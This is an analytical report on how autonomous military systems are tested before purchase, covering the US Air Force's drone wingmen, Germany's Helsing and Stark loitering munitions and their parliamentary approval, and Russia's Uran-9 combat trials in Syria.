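| July 2026 | Airmen fly CCAs with crewed aircraft at Creech, Nevada | Simulated scenarios |
| October 2026 | An F-22 pilot directs a YFQ-44A in flight | One drone, undisclosed tasks |
| 26 October 2026 | Several CCAs fly in formation and practise air combat | Undisclosed number and type |
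| December 2026 | Two of each design join a large exercise | No results by 3 December |

When the Air Force placed the order, both designs could fly, carry missiles and follow commands from the ground. In the YFQ-42A's February test, an operator at a ground console switched on the mission autonomy software and sent it commands for more than four hours, Military Embedded Systems reported. The YFQ-44A flew with Shield AI's software on 24 February, according to Aviation Week's *Collaborative Combat Aircraft Prototypes Progress On Autonomy Tests* (2026). No CCA had fired a missile, and there is no public record of one following commands from a fighter's cockpit.

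The U.S. Air Force's announcement of the order, *Air Force advances future of air superiority with CCA contracts*, states that the aircraft "meet rigorous mission requirements" and are ready for full-scale manufacturing. More public evidence supports the claim about manufacturing than the one about mission requirements. Anduril had already used its production tooling on the prototypes, and Helfrich said the production aircraft would be fundamentally the same. But the Air Force has not published the thresholds the aircraft had to reach to meet the mission requirements. Helfrich said the choice was based on schedule, cost and the performance needed to deliver 150 aircraft by the end of the decade.

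The order also depends on Congress, which had to approve the fiscal 2027 budget before the Air Force could award the first of the contracts' three batches, according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force picks Anduril, General Atomics to build first operational CCA drones*. The Air Force requested $996.5 million to start buying, which would pay for about 33 aircraft at $30 million each.

### The Experimental Operations Unit

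The April exercise let operators give early input. The Air Force had set up the Experimental Operations Unit in 2024 to work out how to use CCAs before they reach ordinary squadrons. For a week its airmen prepared a YFQ-44A for flight, loaded and unloaded weapons, and gave it tasks while it taxied and flew. They used a rugged laptop to upload mission plans, start the take-off and send new orders, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force's Experimental Ops Unit Flies and Maintains Anduril CCA*.

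In the U.S. Air Force's *Experimental Operations Unit accelerates Collaborative Combat Aircraft program*, Lieutenant Colonel Matthew Jensen, the unit's commander, said that every sortie had "a warfighter, not an engineer or test pilot" in control. Anduril said the aircraft needed only a handful of maintainers with a few days of training. However, an official photograph shows Anduril technicians working on the aircraft with the airmen, so the exercise does not show that a unit could keep the aircraft flying without the company's help. A formal operational test would restrict such help.

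Involving operators this early is still an improvement on Patriot. If airmen find the laptop's menus confusing in April, programmers can change them by summer. But the unit's job is to develop tactics, and people who spend two years making a system work may not be the best judges of whether it works. A separate test agency, using pilots from an ordinary squadron, would give a fairer final assessment.

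### The crash of 6 April

On the second day of that exercise, a YFQ-42A crashed shortly after take-off from a company airport in California. Nobody was hurt, but the aircraft was a total loss. The Air Force and General Atomics investigated together and blamed an autopilot miscalculation involving the aircraft's weight and centre of gravity. Flights resumed on 21 May with corrected software, according to General Atomics' *YFQ-42A Returns to Flight Testing* (2026).

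*General Atomics President Explains Autopilot Fault In YFQ-42 Mishap* (Trimble, 2026) gives more detail from the company's president, David Alexander. General Atomics' standard autopilot has flown almost 700,000 sorties, but on slower drones that do not manoeuvre hard. The YFQ-42A needed a new autopilot that could make sharp turns without overstressing the aircraft, and that autopilot had flown only about 43 times.

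Even 43 flights without a crash would have shown only, at 95 per cent confidence, that fewer than about 7 per cent of flights with this autopilot end in a crash. The 700,000 earlier sorties do little to lower that limit, because they tested a different autopilot doing an easier job. The commercial record of the Navy's diesel engines had a similar weakness.

Helfrich said that the crash was not a factor in the production decision, which came 27 days after the YFQ-42A resumed flying. If the engineers correctly identified and fixed the fault, the crash was a poor reason to reject the aircraft. But it also showed that a few dozen flights can leave serious faults undiscovered. The Air Force has not said whether it responded by testing the rest of the autopilot further.

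Buying two designs offers some protection, because in a war a fault in one might not ground the whole fleet. In the April exercise, the YFQ-44A kept flying after the YFQ-42A crashed. Trevithick (2026), in *USAF Orders Both General Atomics’ FQ-42 And Anduril’s FQ-44 Into Production*, also says that buying both spreads the risk, and notes that the Air Force placed the order while still deep in development.

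### Buying the aircraft and the software separately

The Air Force could order the aircraft first because it treats the mission autonomy software as a separate product. Each manufacturer supplies the airframe and the flight software, which works the control surfaces and keeps the aircraft within safe limits. If a pilot orders a drone to search an area, the mission autonomy software plans a route, decides where the drone should fly relative to other aircraft and sends commands to the flight software.

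The two exchange data through the Autonomy Government Reference Architecture (A-GRA), a government-owned standard meant to let the Air Force replace one company's mission autonomy with another's without redesigning the aircraft. The Navy did not have this option with its Orca submarine and depended on Boeing for every software change.

The early evidence for this arrangement is encouraging but limited. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force validates open architecture, expands Collaborative Combat Aircraft ecosystem* (2026) reports that in February Collins Aerospace's software flew on the YFQ-42A and Shield AI's on the YFQ-44A, which Helfrich said proved the Air Force was not locked into a single supplier. A stronger test would run the same software on both aircraft, then repeat the missions with a competitor's. According to UA.News' *US Air Force semi-autonomous drones fly in formation for the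 first time*, the October formation flight used Shield AI's software and might have included both designs, but the company did not say which aircraft took part.

A standard like this ensures that each program can read the other's messages, but not that the two work well together. If the mission autonomy fires a missile and immediately orders a hard turn, for example, the autopilot has to receive the information that one wing is now lighter in time to adjust. The aircraft could be lost even if both programs had passed their own tests, so the companies need to test them together.

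Six companies can sell mission autonomy software to the programme over the next six years. In June the Air Force paid three of them, Anduril, Collins and Shield AI, to compete for the main role. The competition has two six-month phases. After the first, which should end around mid-December 2026, the Air Force plans to keep one or two companies. By summer 2027 the winner must meet the criteria for initial operational capability, the point at which the Air Force considers a first group of aircraft ready for use.

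That is a proper exit criterion, but the Air Force has not published its contents. The final software choice also appears to have slipped. Early in 2026, officials hoped to select both the aircraft and the mission autonomy software by the end of the year, according to Autonomy Global's *An Inside Look at the Air Force’s Robot Wingmen*. The aircraft contracts came four months early, but the choice of a main software supplier moved into 2027.

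The contract gives the companies a reason to keep improving their software. The Air Force will pay the full licence fee only if the software meets operators' needs, and it plans a large fly-off after three years that could lead it to replace the current winner. Reducing the fee is a useful penalty for faults such as a clumsy display, but it would not make up for software that fails in its first battle.

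### The X-62A tests

Before the CCAs flew, the best-known evidence that AI could handle air combat came from the X-62A, an F-16 modified so that a computer could fly it. From December 2022, AI agents flew it in tests for DARPA, with safety pilots aboard who could switch the agents off. By September 2023, the agents were flying practice dogfights against a crewed F-16. DARPA reported that the two aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at up to 1,200 miles per hour, and that the safety pilots never had to take over during the dogfights.

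The agents had learned to fly by machine learning in simulation, so controlling a real fighter that close to another aircraft while respecting the safety rules human pilots follow in training was an achievement. The tests also showed how quickly engineers could revise such software. DARPA counted more than 100,000 lines of changes to flight-critical software over 21 test flights. Because the software kept changing, the flights were not repeated trials of one system, and nobody can calculate the final version's reliability from them.

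The X-62A tests left out much of what a CCA has to do. The agents fought at close range, fired no missiles and did not have to interpret orders from a pilot in another aircraft. DARPA did not publish who won. The safety pilots also provided a backup that a CCA lacks. If its mission autonomy behaves dangerously, the drone must rely on its own flight software or on an operator who may be 50 kilometres away.

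A separate Air Force project used three other converted F-16s. The Congressional Research Service describes the project as a way to teach pilots how autonomous software behaves and so reduce the risk for CCAs.

### What a change of software should require

If the Air Force spent a year testing the FQ-44A with Shield AI's software and then chose Collins's, much of the earlier evidence would still be valid, because the engine, the landing gear and the range at a given speed do not depend on who wrote the mission autonomy. The flight software also limits what any mission autonomy can do to the aircraft. Alexander explained that engineers protect the YFQ-42A by limiting the commands, so if a program commanded an excessively sharp turn, the aircraft should make a gentler one.

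But those limits would not prevent a collision, because the new software could steer the drone into an F-22 without any sharp maneuver. Testers would have to repeat the tests of anything that depends on the drone's decisions: how it keeps its distance from other aircraft, interprets orders, finds targets and behaves when it loses contact. They could run thousands of these cases in simulation first, including every case the old software failed. They would then use a smaller number of flights to check that the simulation was right.

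The flights have to cover both aircraft, because the FQ-42A and FQ-44A handle differently. Showing 95 per cent reliability at 95 per cent confidence takes 59 missions without a failure. Testing three software packages on both aircraft to that standard would take 354 missions, compared with 118 once the Air Force has chosen a single package. Running the full test on all three would therefore be wasteful, but with a much shorter test the Air Force could pick the wrong one.

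Pilots would need retesting too. If one company's drone holds its position when an order is ambiguous and another's continues towards the target, a pilot who has trained with the first could dangerously misjudge what the second will do.

Weapons release deserves the most caution. In ground tests, testers could create 299 situations in which the drone has a target but the operator withholds permission to fire. If the drone never tried to fire, they could be 95 per cent confident that it would try in at most 1 per cent of such cases, which is still far too often for a live missile. A better design would put the permission check in a small, separate program that the mission software cannot override. Engineers could then examine that program exhaustively and leave it unchanged when they switch mission software suppliers. The Air Force has not said publicly whether the CCAs work this way.

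Frequent updates make all this harder. Shield AI expects the Air Force to eventually fly a mission, update the software overnight and fly again the next day. That would be very useful against an enemy who changes tactics, but each version might fly only a few times before the next replaced it. A reasonable rule would accept an overnight simulation as the test for a change to formation spacing, but require new flights for a change to how the drone identifies targets. The Pentagon's autonomous-weapons directive already calls for suitable testing of changes but lets the Pentagon's test office decide how much.

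DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) recommended completing tests with the hardware and software intended for fielding. Testers therefore cannot finish a full operational test of the CCAs until the Air Force has chosen the software. If the fly-off three years later has a different winner, they will have to repeat much of that test.

### What the pilot commands and what the drone decides

In October 2026 an F-22 pilot directed a YFQ-44A drone from the air. The Air Force compared the pilot to a quarterback, who calls a play without telling each player how to move. *US Air Force F-22 pilot controls unmanned FQ-44 in flight* (Stassis, 2026) reports that the drone's software turned the pilot's broad instructions into manoeuvres and simulated combat tasks. The service did not disclose the manoeuvres, the tasks or whose software the drone was using, according to Airforce Technology's *F-22 directs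 YFQ-44A drone in airborne autonomy test*.

The rule for weapons is stricter. CCAs "will not autonomously employ weapons", and only a human operator can decide to release one, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force conducts live-fire test for Collaborative Combat Aircraft program*. In the same announcement, General Dale White said the July test had shown that a CCA can carry out the firing sequence by itself "within pilot-defined parameters".

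These statements are compatible, but whether the drone counts as a semi-autonomous or an autonomous weapon under Directive 3000.09 depends on the parameters. If a pilot marked one enemy fighter and permitted a shot once it came within range, the drone would be semi-autonomous, even though it would fly into position and pick the moment to fire. It would be autonomous if the pilot could permit shots at any hostile fighter in a certain area, like the loitering munition sent to hunt tanks inside a box on a map. The Air Force's promise seems to rule that out. Lieutenant Colonel Lyndon Bartlett, the Experimental Operations Unit's director of operations, has also mentioned a button that he pushes "to say 'target'", which suggests that the operator picks each target.

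The Air Force often calls the aircraft "semi-autonomous," but that doesn't settle the matter, because Anduril used the same word for the YFQ-44A's first flight, where it plainly referred to flying.

The Air Force also says that the operator keeps command of the aircraft at all times. This is easy to arrange over a test range in California, but an enemy would try to jam the link. A drone that has lost contact cannot receive permission to fire, so under the Air Force's rule it would have to hold its fire or act on permission it had already received. Testers need to know how long that permission lasts. If the link fails ten seconds after a pilot authorises a shot, the pilot cannot cancel it, even if the target has flown behind an airliner.

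The pilot's workload is another open question. The Army's ground robots needed almost four soldiers each in 2024, but the Air Force assumes two drones per fighter in its planning, and the F-35 and F-22 have only one pilot. In the October test, the pilot had one drone. An Air Force general has warned that pilots controlling CCAs risk being overwhelmed by data, according to a headline linked in *USAF ‘Fighter Drones’ Fly Cross-Country To Their First Large Scale Exercise* (Trevithick and Altman, 2026). The software can reduce how many instructions a pilot has to give, but a pilot who barely has time to look at the second drone will probably approve whatever the software proposes.

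### Is it worth building before testing is finished?

Helfrich argued in the U.S. Air Force announcement about the April exercise that troops are far better off with an "85% solution" today than with a perfect one that never arrives. This argument for speed has considerable merit. Major programmes are slow, which is also why the Navy bought its drone ships quickly. Pilots can't develop tactics for aircraft that don't exist, and Anduril expects its first production aircraft to support continued testing. A larger test fleet would also produce results sooner. If one aircraft can fly 60 test missions in a year, ten can fly the same number in about five weeks.

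The argument is weaker than the slogan suggests, because it matters which 15 per cent is missing. A drone with 85 per cent of the planned range would still be useful close to the front, but one that can't reliably avoid the fighter beside it shouldn't fly, even if everything else works. Helfrich also compares the early aircraft with one that never arrives, when the realistic alternative was to wait until summer 2027 for the software competition to finish.

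The F-35 shows the risk of building aircraft before their software works properly. Lockheed Martin did this with jets that had new computer hardware, and the services eventually agreed to accept them with cut-down software that disabled some combat functions. DOT&E reported that by the end of September 2025 the services had taken delivery of 158 of these jets, none of them capable of combat. The Army had a worse outcome with an augmented-reality headset. GAO reported in June 2026 that the programme had produced nearly 10,000 headsets that do not meet soldiers' needs and will go into storage.

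The CCA programme's separation of hardware and software is supposed to prevent this, and it should when the only problem is bad code, because the Air Force can load better code into every aircraft. But the F-35's trouble was also with software for hardware that the manufacturer had already built. The makers of the FQ-42A and FQ-44A chose their computers, sensors and radios before anyone knew which mission software the Air Force would choose. If that software needs more computing power than the aircraft have, mechanics will have to upgrade the computers in every aircraft already delivered.

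Some invented figures show when this would matter. If a new computer cost $500,000 to buy and install, upgrading 33 aircraft would cost $16.5 million and upgrading 150 would cost $75 million. If each aircraft cost $30 million, the upgrade would add less than 2 per cent to the purchase price, which might be a fair price for a year's head start. A weak wing would cost far more to fix. If the software were late, 150 aircraft worth up to $4.5 billion could be waiting for it.

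On these figures, a small first batch is easy to justify because the programme needs those aircraft for testing anyway, but buying the next two batches before the software has passed is harder to defend. The Air Force could tie the size of each batch to test results, and Helfrich said the number ordered would depend partly on how well the companies deliver "capability at speed and scale". But he also said the promise of 150 aircraft by the end of the decade sets a minimum for the total across the batches. That makes it difficult to slow down if the tests go badly.

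Congress could make the imbalance worse by cutting research money, which pays for much of the work on software and testing. The House version of the defence bill would cut nearly $137 million, a tenth, from the $1.37 billion requested for CCA research, according to MeriTalk's *Air Force Tests Collaborative Combat Aircraft in Operational Exercise*.

### What the Air Force still has to show

No CCA has yet shown publicly that it can destroy a real target. A code on the photograph in the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force conducts live-fire test for Collaborative Combat Aircraft* suggests that the YFQ-44A's missile shot was on 10 July, about three weeks after the order. The missile was inert and the target existed only as data, as a spokesperson confirmed to Air Force Times in *Air Force completes first-ever CCA live-fire test with Anduril YFQ-44A* (2026). The test was good evidence that the missile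 separates safely and that the command to fire gets through. The next step would be to shoot at target drones that turn, jam and release decoys, with friendly aircraft nearby that the CCA must not attack.

Stassis (2026) reported in *First-ever Collaborative Combat Aircraft fly in formation, demonstrate air combat maneuvers* that CCAs practised tactics against aircraft beyond visual range during the October formation flight. Nobody has published how often the drones had to break off or how close they came to one another. Keeping them from hitting crewed aircraft remains a challenge, according to a headline about the Marine Corps that Trevithick and Altman also cite.

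Tom's Hardware's *F-22 Raptor pilot successfully demonstrates command of 'wingman' fighter drone* lists jamming, lost communications and operation from basic airfields among the remaining hurdles. In August, after the order, the Air Force was still trying out portable ground control stations from five vendors.

The largest test so far has just begun. In early December two YFQ-42s and two YFQ-44s flew about 1,785 miles from Nevada to Florida for Emerald Flag, an exercise focused on networks and command. Bartlett said in September that it would be the first live run of a CCA's whole chain of tasks and the first time CCAs joined older and newer fighters in a combined attack. He expected it to be small, and wanted to learn whether the radio works and whether pilots trust the drones.

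The most useful test for deciding whether to field the aircraft would compare the same missions flown by four fighters alone and by four fighters with eight drones. The Air Force could fly them against the same opponents and count the losses on both sides and the shots at friendly aircraft. The test would need ordinary squadron pilots, the chosen software and some missions with the links jammed.

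The law may require something close to this. A programme normally counts as major when its development spending exceeds $1 billion, and the 2027 research request alone is above that. Initial operational testing should therefore come before full-rate production, unless the Air Force uses one of the exempt routes. There is little independent evidence on the CCAs so far. GAO's July 2026 assessment has no separate entry on them, and neither does the test office's latest annual report, which covers the year to September 2025. By then, only one of the two designs had flown.

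## Germany's attack drones: troop trials, contracts and parliament

Germany ordered thousands of attack drones in February 2026, four months after one of the two models missed every target in its trials. As with the American drone wingmen, the order came before testing was finished. But a committee of the German parliament must approve each large arms contract, and it used that power to limit the spending and keep the right to vote on later orders.

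Many German lawmakers used to be wary of arming drones, but Defense News' *Once reluctant Germany goes big on one way attack drones* (2026) describes how far their views have shifted since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. In April 2025 the defence ministry confirmed that it had bought a large number of loitering munitions from Stark and Helsing for long trials with troops, according to Calibre Defence's *Germany orders loitering munitions from Stark and Helsing*. Helsing's HX-2 and Stark's Virtus are both loitering munitions. The HX-2 takes off from a catapult, while the Virtus is larger, at about 30 kg, and takes off vertically.

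### Four misses in October 2025

In October 2025 Stark flew its Virtus attack drone at Haraka Storm, a British Army exercise in Kenya, and with the German army near Munster in Lower Saxony. The Financial Times reported that the drones hit nothing in four attempts. According to a summary of that report by the Turkish outlet Harici, one drone lost control near Munster and crashed into woodland, and the battery of another caught fire on impact in Kenya. Stark had taken four drones to Kenya and launched two. An anonymous source told Resilience Media that both missed "considerably" (*At Haraka Storm, failure is a ‘feature, not a bug’ for Stark*). The Jerusalem Post reported that Helsing completed its own demonstration in Kenya, but did not say how many targets it hit.

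Stark defended its method, describing its philosophy as "disciplined experimentation and rapid iteration", according to Militarnyi's *Drone startup Stark clarifies reports on UK and German army trials*. In a reply quoted by The Spectator, it said that it had crashed "a hundred times" and that this was how it tested. The newspaper's sources counted a missed target as a failure, but Stark considers a miss a normal result of testing, and presumably a failure only if the engineers learn nothing from it.

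The stricter definition fits better here because the British Army uses Haraka Storm to try out equipment before buying it. Its evaluators therefore had good reason to count misses. A company that wants a flight treated as an experiment should say so beforehand.

Four misses in four attempts are a small sample but still informative. If the attempts were independent, a drone that hits half the time would miss all four only once in 16 series, and we can say with 95 per cent confidence that the true hit rate was below about 53 per cent. The October version was therefore probably not ready for troops, but the misses reveal little about a later version with the faults fixed.

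The HX-2's record is also disputed. Leaked Ukrainian documents put its combat hit rate at 36 per cent, and only about a quarter of the drones at the front took off, mainly because of catapult faults, according to Origo's *300 millió eurós üzlet* (2026). Helsing rejected the figures as misleading or out of date. If they were right, and the hit rate covers only drones that took off, 100 drones would produce about nine hits. Engineers can reasonably exclude launch failures when they judge the guidance software, but those failures still reduce the number of drones that a unit under attack can use.

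According to MOPO's *„Wichtiger Schritt“: Bundeswehr bekommt Kamikazedrohnen*, the German army is buying different versions from those used in Ukraine, so its drones no longer count as combat-proven. The failures in Ukraine, and any successes there, are therefore weaker evidence of how the German versions will perform.

Two more tests took place before the contracts. The army flew several makers' drones, without live warheads, as a swarm in the Altmark, a training area in Saxony-Anhalt, according to Világgazdaság's *Németország bemutatta az új szuperfegyverét* (2025). Stark and the warhead maker TDW also tested the Virtus warhead in Bavaria, and it went through more than 800 mm of armour steel. This was good evidence about the warhead, but it didn't show whether Virtus could reach its target, which had been the problem in October.

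### What parliament approved

Defence contracts worth more than €25 million go to the budget committee of the Bundestag, the lower house of parliament. On 25 February 2026 the committee considered two framework contracts for the "series procurement" of loitering munitions, according to its published agenda (Bundestag, *Tagesordnung 30. Sitzung*, 2026). The ministry's paper on one of the contracts was restricted.

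The committee approved first orders of about €270 million each, for 4,300 HX-2s and 2,200 Virtuses, according to Großwald's *Bundestag Approves Helsing HX-2 and Stark Defence Virtus Loitering Munition Procurement*. That is roughly €63,000 per HX-2 and €123,000 per Virtus. A Stark manager has said a Virtus costs less than €100,000, so the order probably includes other equipment or services.

The ministry had wanted the option to spend up to €1.46 billion with Helsing and €2.86 billion with Stark, according to procurement papers that the Financial Times obtained and DroneXL (2026) summarised. The committee capped purchases at €1 billion per company. Spending above the cap needs a new justification, a price check and another vote. The committee also wants to approve each further order below the cap, although its consent to a framework contract normally covers the whole value, according to ZDFheute's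 *Haushaltsausschuss billigt Kamikaze-Drohnen für Bundeswehr*. The ministry must also report on progress.

In September, Stark was still describing its contract as a €2.9 billion framework, of which parliament had approved €1 billion, according to Deutsche Wirtschaftsnachrichten's *Drohnenhersteller Stark Defence*. The contract may therefore still include the original ceiling, even though the ministry cannot spend up to it without the committee's consent.

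The government can cancel the contracts if a manufacturer fails the qualification tests, in which the army checks whether the whole system meets its requirements. STARK (2026) says that it must deliver several thousand systems within two years of successful qualification, so the deadline for most of the drones depends on passing. The contracts also include an innovation clause meant to keep the technology up to date, according to Table.Media's *How the Bundeswehr wants to keep its combat drones up to date* (2026). The cancellation criteria are true exit criteria, but they are not public, so outsiders cannot tell whether a drone that performed as Virtus did in October 2025 would fail them.

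The ministry also classed the drones as munitions instead of aircraft to make certification easier, according to taz's *Stark und Helsing erhalten Zuschlag*. That classification suits a weapon that flies once and explodes better than it suits Virtus in training, when the drone carries no explosive and can land and fly again, possibly over the same soldiers many times.

### How much control the committee has

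The US Congress can also attach conditions to funding, and it wrote the 720-hour engine test into law. But the German committee votes on individual contracts, so after the first batch it can ask how many drones hit their targets and refuse to pay for a second. In Britain, the riskiest cases go to senior officials or ministers.

The committee had the least power at the start, when it approved 6,500 drones based on demonstrations while the makers were still developing them. Ulrich Thoden, defence spokesman for the opposition Left party, doubted that the necessary tests had succeeded or that either model was ready for mass production.

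The committee also depends on what the ministry tells it. In April 2026 it considered a third framework contract, with Rheinmetall, Germany's largest arms maker. Shortly before the vote, lawmakers had not received prices or quantities, according to a Spiegel report cited by junge Welt. The committee approved the purchase on 15 April, Janes (2026) reported. The first order was likely to be worth almost €300 million, according to DefenseMirror's *Rheinmetall Likely to Receive German Army’s Euro 2.4 Billion Loitering Munitions Contract* (2026).

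Rheinmetall had reportedly missed the first round because it had no working demonstrator, and it announced a successful demonstration only in February. Andreas Schwarz, the Social Democrats' lead on the defence budget, said lawmakers wanted "to treat everybody equally". Giving similar sums to companies with different test records weakens the link between results and orders. But a third supplier makes the threat to cancel more believable, because the army could drop one company and still buy drones from the other two.

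### Tests in 2026, and where delivery stands

The German armed forces finished live-warhead tests of Virtus at the end of August and of the HX-2 in mid-November, according to hartpunkt's *Bundeswehr schließt Hot-Strike-Testkampagne mit Loitering Munition Virtus und HX-2 erfolgreich ab* (2026). The procurement agency's announcement, *Loitering Munition* (2026), instead places the tests in one week of November and doesn't give separate dates for the two drones. Much of the testing took place at Meppen, the military's weapons test centre. The drones had to hit set targets reliably, and their warheads had to work on impact. The agency called the tests successful but did not disclose the number of launches or the success rate, according to UA.News' *German attack drones pass live-fire tests*.

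On 22 November, troops began the first tactical tests at Rudninkai in Lithuania. Drones from both companies, carrying inert warheads, hit tanks while the army chief, Christian Freuding, watched, according to *German army starts testing kamikaze drones and AI targeting tool in Lithuania* (2026), a Reuters report in the Cyprus Mail.

| Trial | Drone | Attempts | Hits | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
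| October 2025, Kenya | Virtus | 2 | 0 | Financial Times, Resilience Media |
| October 2025, near Munster | Virtus | 2 | 0 | Financial Times |
| Late 2025, Altmark | Several makers' drones | Not published | Not published | Világgazdaság |
| August 2026, live warheads | Virtus | Not published | "Successful" | hartpunkt |
| November 2026, live warheads | HX-2 | Not published | "Successful" | Procurement agency, hartpunkt |
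| 22 November 2026, Rudninkai | Both | Not published | Both hit tanks | Reuters |

Only the leaked trials have published hit rates. The later hits are encouraging, especially for Virtus, but a hit on the first attempt is weak evidence of reliability, because even a drone with a 36 per cent hit rate would achieve one more than a third of the time.

In early October, hartpunkt's *Loitering Munition Systeme mittlerer Reichweite* (2026) described the joint qualification of both drones as nearly complete, but the qualification was still running on 19 November. The procurement agency expected the first drones to be delivered by the end of 2026, for training, so some may reach German soldiers before qualification ends. The 45th Armoured Brigade in Lithuania is due to be the first large unit equipped with the drones, from 2027. By early December, the government did not appear to have announced that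 qualification was complete or that any drones had been delivered.

Denmark has also begun to introduce Virtus. Members of a Danish intelligence regiment have become the first in their country to complete operator training, according to hartpunkt's *Dänische Aufklärungstruppe führt Loitering-Munition-System Virtus ein* (2026).

### Should the contracts have waited for hits?

Misses are normal while engineers develop a weapon, and they show what needs fixing. Will Stone, a British member of parliament and former soldier, argues in *What Is the Real Cost of Perceived Failure in Defence Tech?* that it is much better to fail in training than in war. If armies punished every miss, companies would also have a reason to choose easy tests.

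If the committee had held back each order until live-warhead tests were complete, it would also have delayed the Virtus order by about six months and the HX-2 order by almost nine. The Lithuania brigade is supposed to be fully operational by the end of 2027, and Germany is running development, testing and training partly in parallel to meet such dates.

But misses in development justify more development, not the order for thousands of drones that Germany placed. Within days of the October trials, the government was planning contracts of about €300 million for each of three companies, according to DroneXL's *Germany Awards $950M Drone Contract Despite Disastrous Test Results* (2025). Better evidence would have been cheap by comparison. Showing a 90 per cent hit rate with 95 per cent confidence takes 29 straight hits, which at €100,000 per drone would use up €2.9 million of hardware, about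 1 per cent of one company's first order.

The German contracts are a reasonable compromise if the qualification tests are demanding and the government is willing to cancel. But cancelling would save little if the companies receive most of the money before they qualify, and the amount they receive by then is not public. It would have been safer to buy a few hundred drones of each type for tests and training, and release the rest of the money after a set number of hits. Boris Pistorius, the defence minister, said nobody knows whether drones will still dominate the battlefield in five years, which is another reason to buy in small batches.

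### What the operator confirms

The German anti-militarist research group IMI (2026) complained that the public debate was about whether the drones work, with little discussion of whether Germany should have them. The two questions overlap, because whether Germany should have the drones depends partly on whether human control of them works.

The drones take off without a target, and a soldier on the ground assigns one later, according to confidential committee papers that Reuters saw and Lrytas' *Žiniasklaida* (2026) described. Software analyses the sensor data and proposes targets. Once the operator approves an attack, the drone locks on and dives. In US terminology, the weapons are semi-autonomous as long as they have no mode for choosing targets themselves.

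It is less clear what happens when the radio link fails. Stark has advertised that Virtus can navigate and strike with little or no contact with its operator, according to United24 Media's *Germany’s Stark Unveils Virtus AI-Driven Suicide Drone Inspired by Ukrainian Battlefield Experience*. This may mean only that Virtus can finish an attack a soldier has approved. It dives at 250 km/h, covering the last kilometre in about 14 seconds, and nobody can call it off if jamming cuts the link during that time. The claim could also mean that Virtus picks a target itself after losing contact. Neither Stark nor the ministry appears to have said publicly whether the German version can do this.

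The Jerusalem Post reports that Virtus can return to its operator if it finds no target. Another report, based on an interview with Stark, describes the drone instead crashing and exploding where there are no people. Both could be true, depending on how much battery is left. But a drone without a link to its operator would have to find an empty place by itself, and testers should check that ability as carefully as its ability to find tanks.

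The previous German government's 2021 coalition agreement rejected lethal autonomous weapons that are completely outside human control and supported an international ban. That wording arguably does not rule out a drone that attacks any tank it finds in an area chosen by a soldier, though the Pentagon would call such a drone autonomous. The committee papers describe a stricter arrangement, in which a soldier assigns each target.

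Testers could check whether a drone attacks without approval by flying it over a tank, cutting the link before the operator approves an attack, and seeing whether it dives. The procurement agency's account of the live-warhead tests covers the approach, the hit and the explosion, but doesn't mention such a test.

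## Russia's Uran-9 and Ukraine's drones and ground robots: testing in combat

Russia and Ukraine have both tested military robots in combat. Russia tested one large armed vehicle, the Uran-9, in Syria and recorded serious faults, and within a year the maker announced that the army had accepted it. Ukraine approves hundreds of cheaper models a year after a short check and relies on units at the front to find out which ones work.

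### What went wrong in Syria

The Uran-9 is a 12-tonne tracked vehicle with a 30 mm cannon, a machine gun, anti-tank missiles and rocket flamethrowers. Its operators steer it by radio from a mobile command station. According to Ukrainska Pravda's *Russia's army of robots* (2026), Russia presented it as a breakthrough in 2016.

The Syrian results became public in April 2018, when Andrei Anisimov of the Russian defence ministry's 3rd Central Research Institute described them at a conference in St Petersburg. The fullest English accounts of the talk are Bendett's *Russian Ground Battlefield Robots* (2018) and Defence Blog's *Syrian combat trials expose flaws in Russia's unmanned mini-tank*.

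| Function | What Anisimov reported |
|---|---|
| Control range | 300–500 metres among low buildings, against a design range of up to 3 km |
| Radio link | 17 losses of up to a minute and two of up to an hour and a half |
| Sensors | Identified targets at no more than 2 km, and one optical system gave many false signals |
| Cannon | Six delays and one complete failure; it could fire only when the vehicle was stationary |
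| Running gear | Unreliable rollers and suspension springs, with frequent repairs in the field |

The short control range defeats much of the vehicle's purpose, because it puts the operators within reach of the weapons they were supposed to avoid. The 19 link losses are harder to judge, because neither account gives the number of missions or hours, so their rate is unknown. But two of them left an armed vehicle out of control for up to 90 minutes, which would be unacceptable at almost any rate.

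Russia could have discovered most of these problems without a war. Bendett points out that a published test video showed the Uran-9 in a large open field, firing its machine gun on the move but its cannon only when stationary. A test on a Russian range could have quickly exposed the radio problem if the ministry had required crews to keep control at 2 km with a row of houses in the way.

Anisimov concluded that such robots would not be able to fight effectively for another 10 to 15 years. Until then, he wanted armies to use them alongside troops against fortified positions, with repair crews nearby.

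### When the army accepted it

In January 2019, nine months after the conference, Vladimir Dmitriev, the head of the arms maker Kalashnikov, announced that the Russian military had accepted the Uran-9. Kalashnikov had recently taken over the robot's manufacturer, and Dmitriev said the first production batch was almost complete, according to RT's *Russian bots* (2019). He added that use in Syria had helped engineers find improvements before mass production, but the report does not list any. A few months earlier, an industry source had claimed "high performance" in Syria but admitted that work continued on the control range, response time and bandwidth, according to C4Defence's *Russia's Uran-9 to be upgraded*. Russia does not appear to have published a second set of measurements to compare with Anisimov's.

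In October 2021 General Oleg Salyukov, commander of the Ground Forces, gave a different date, telling the ministry's newspaper that his forces would accept the Uran-9 during 2022. They would then use it in "experimental military service" to work out how many to buy, Cranny-Evans (2021) reported for Janes. Salyukov's date is more reliable, because the military decides when to accept a weapon and Dmitriev was selling it. The army had probably taken vehicles for trials before it formally adopted the design. In 2021 the defence minister, Sergei Shoigu, announced an experimental unit with five sets of four vehicles, according to European Security & Defence.

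The ministry said that the Uran-9 joined an exercise for the first time in September 2021 and destroyed targets 3 to 5 km away with missiles, flamethrowers, cannon and machine guns, according to Kommersant's *Российские военные впервые применили роботов «Уран-9» и «Нерехта» на учениях* (2021). Machine guns and infantry flamethrowers do not reach that far, so the distance probably applies only to the missiles. It is also beyond the 2 km at which the sensors could identify targets in Syria, so engineers may have fitted better sensors, or the operators may have known where the targets were.

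Claims about the Uran-9's autonomy also went beyond the evidence. It was routinely described as able to drive itself to a target a human had chosen, but Bendett said in Breaking Defense's *Inside Russia's Robot Army* (2021) that all public test data still showed an operator steering it.

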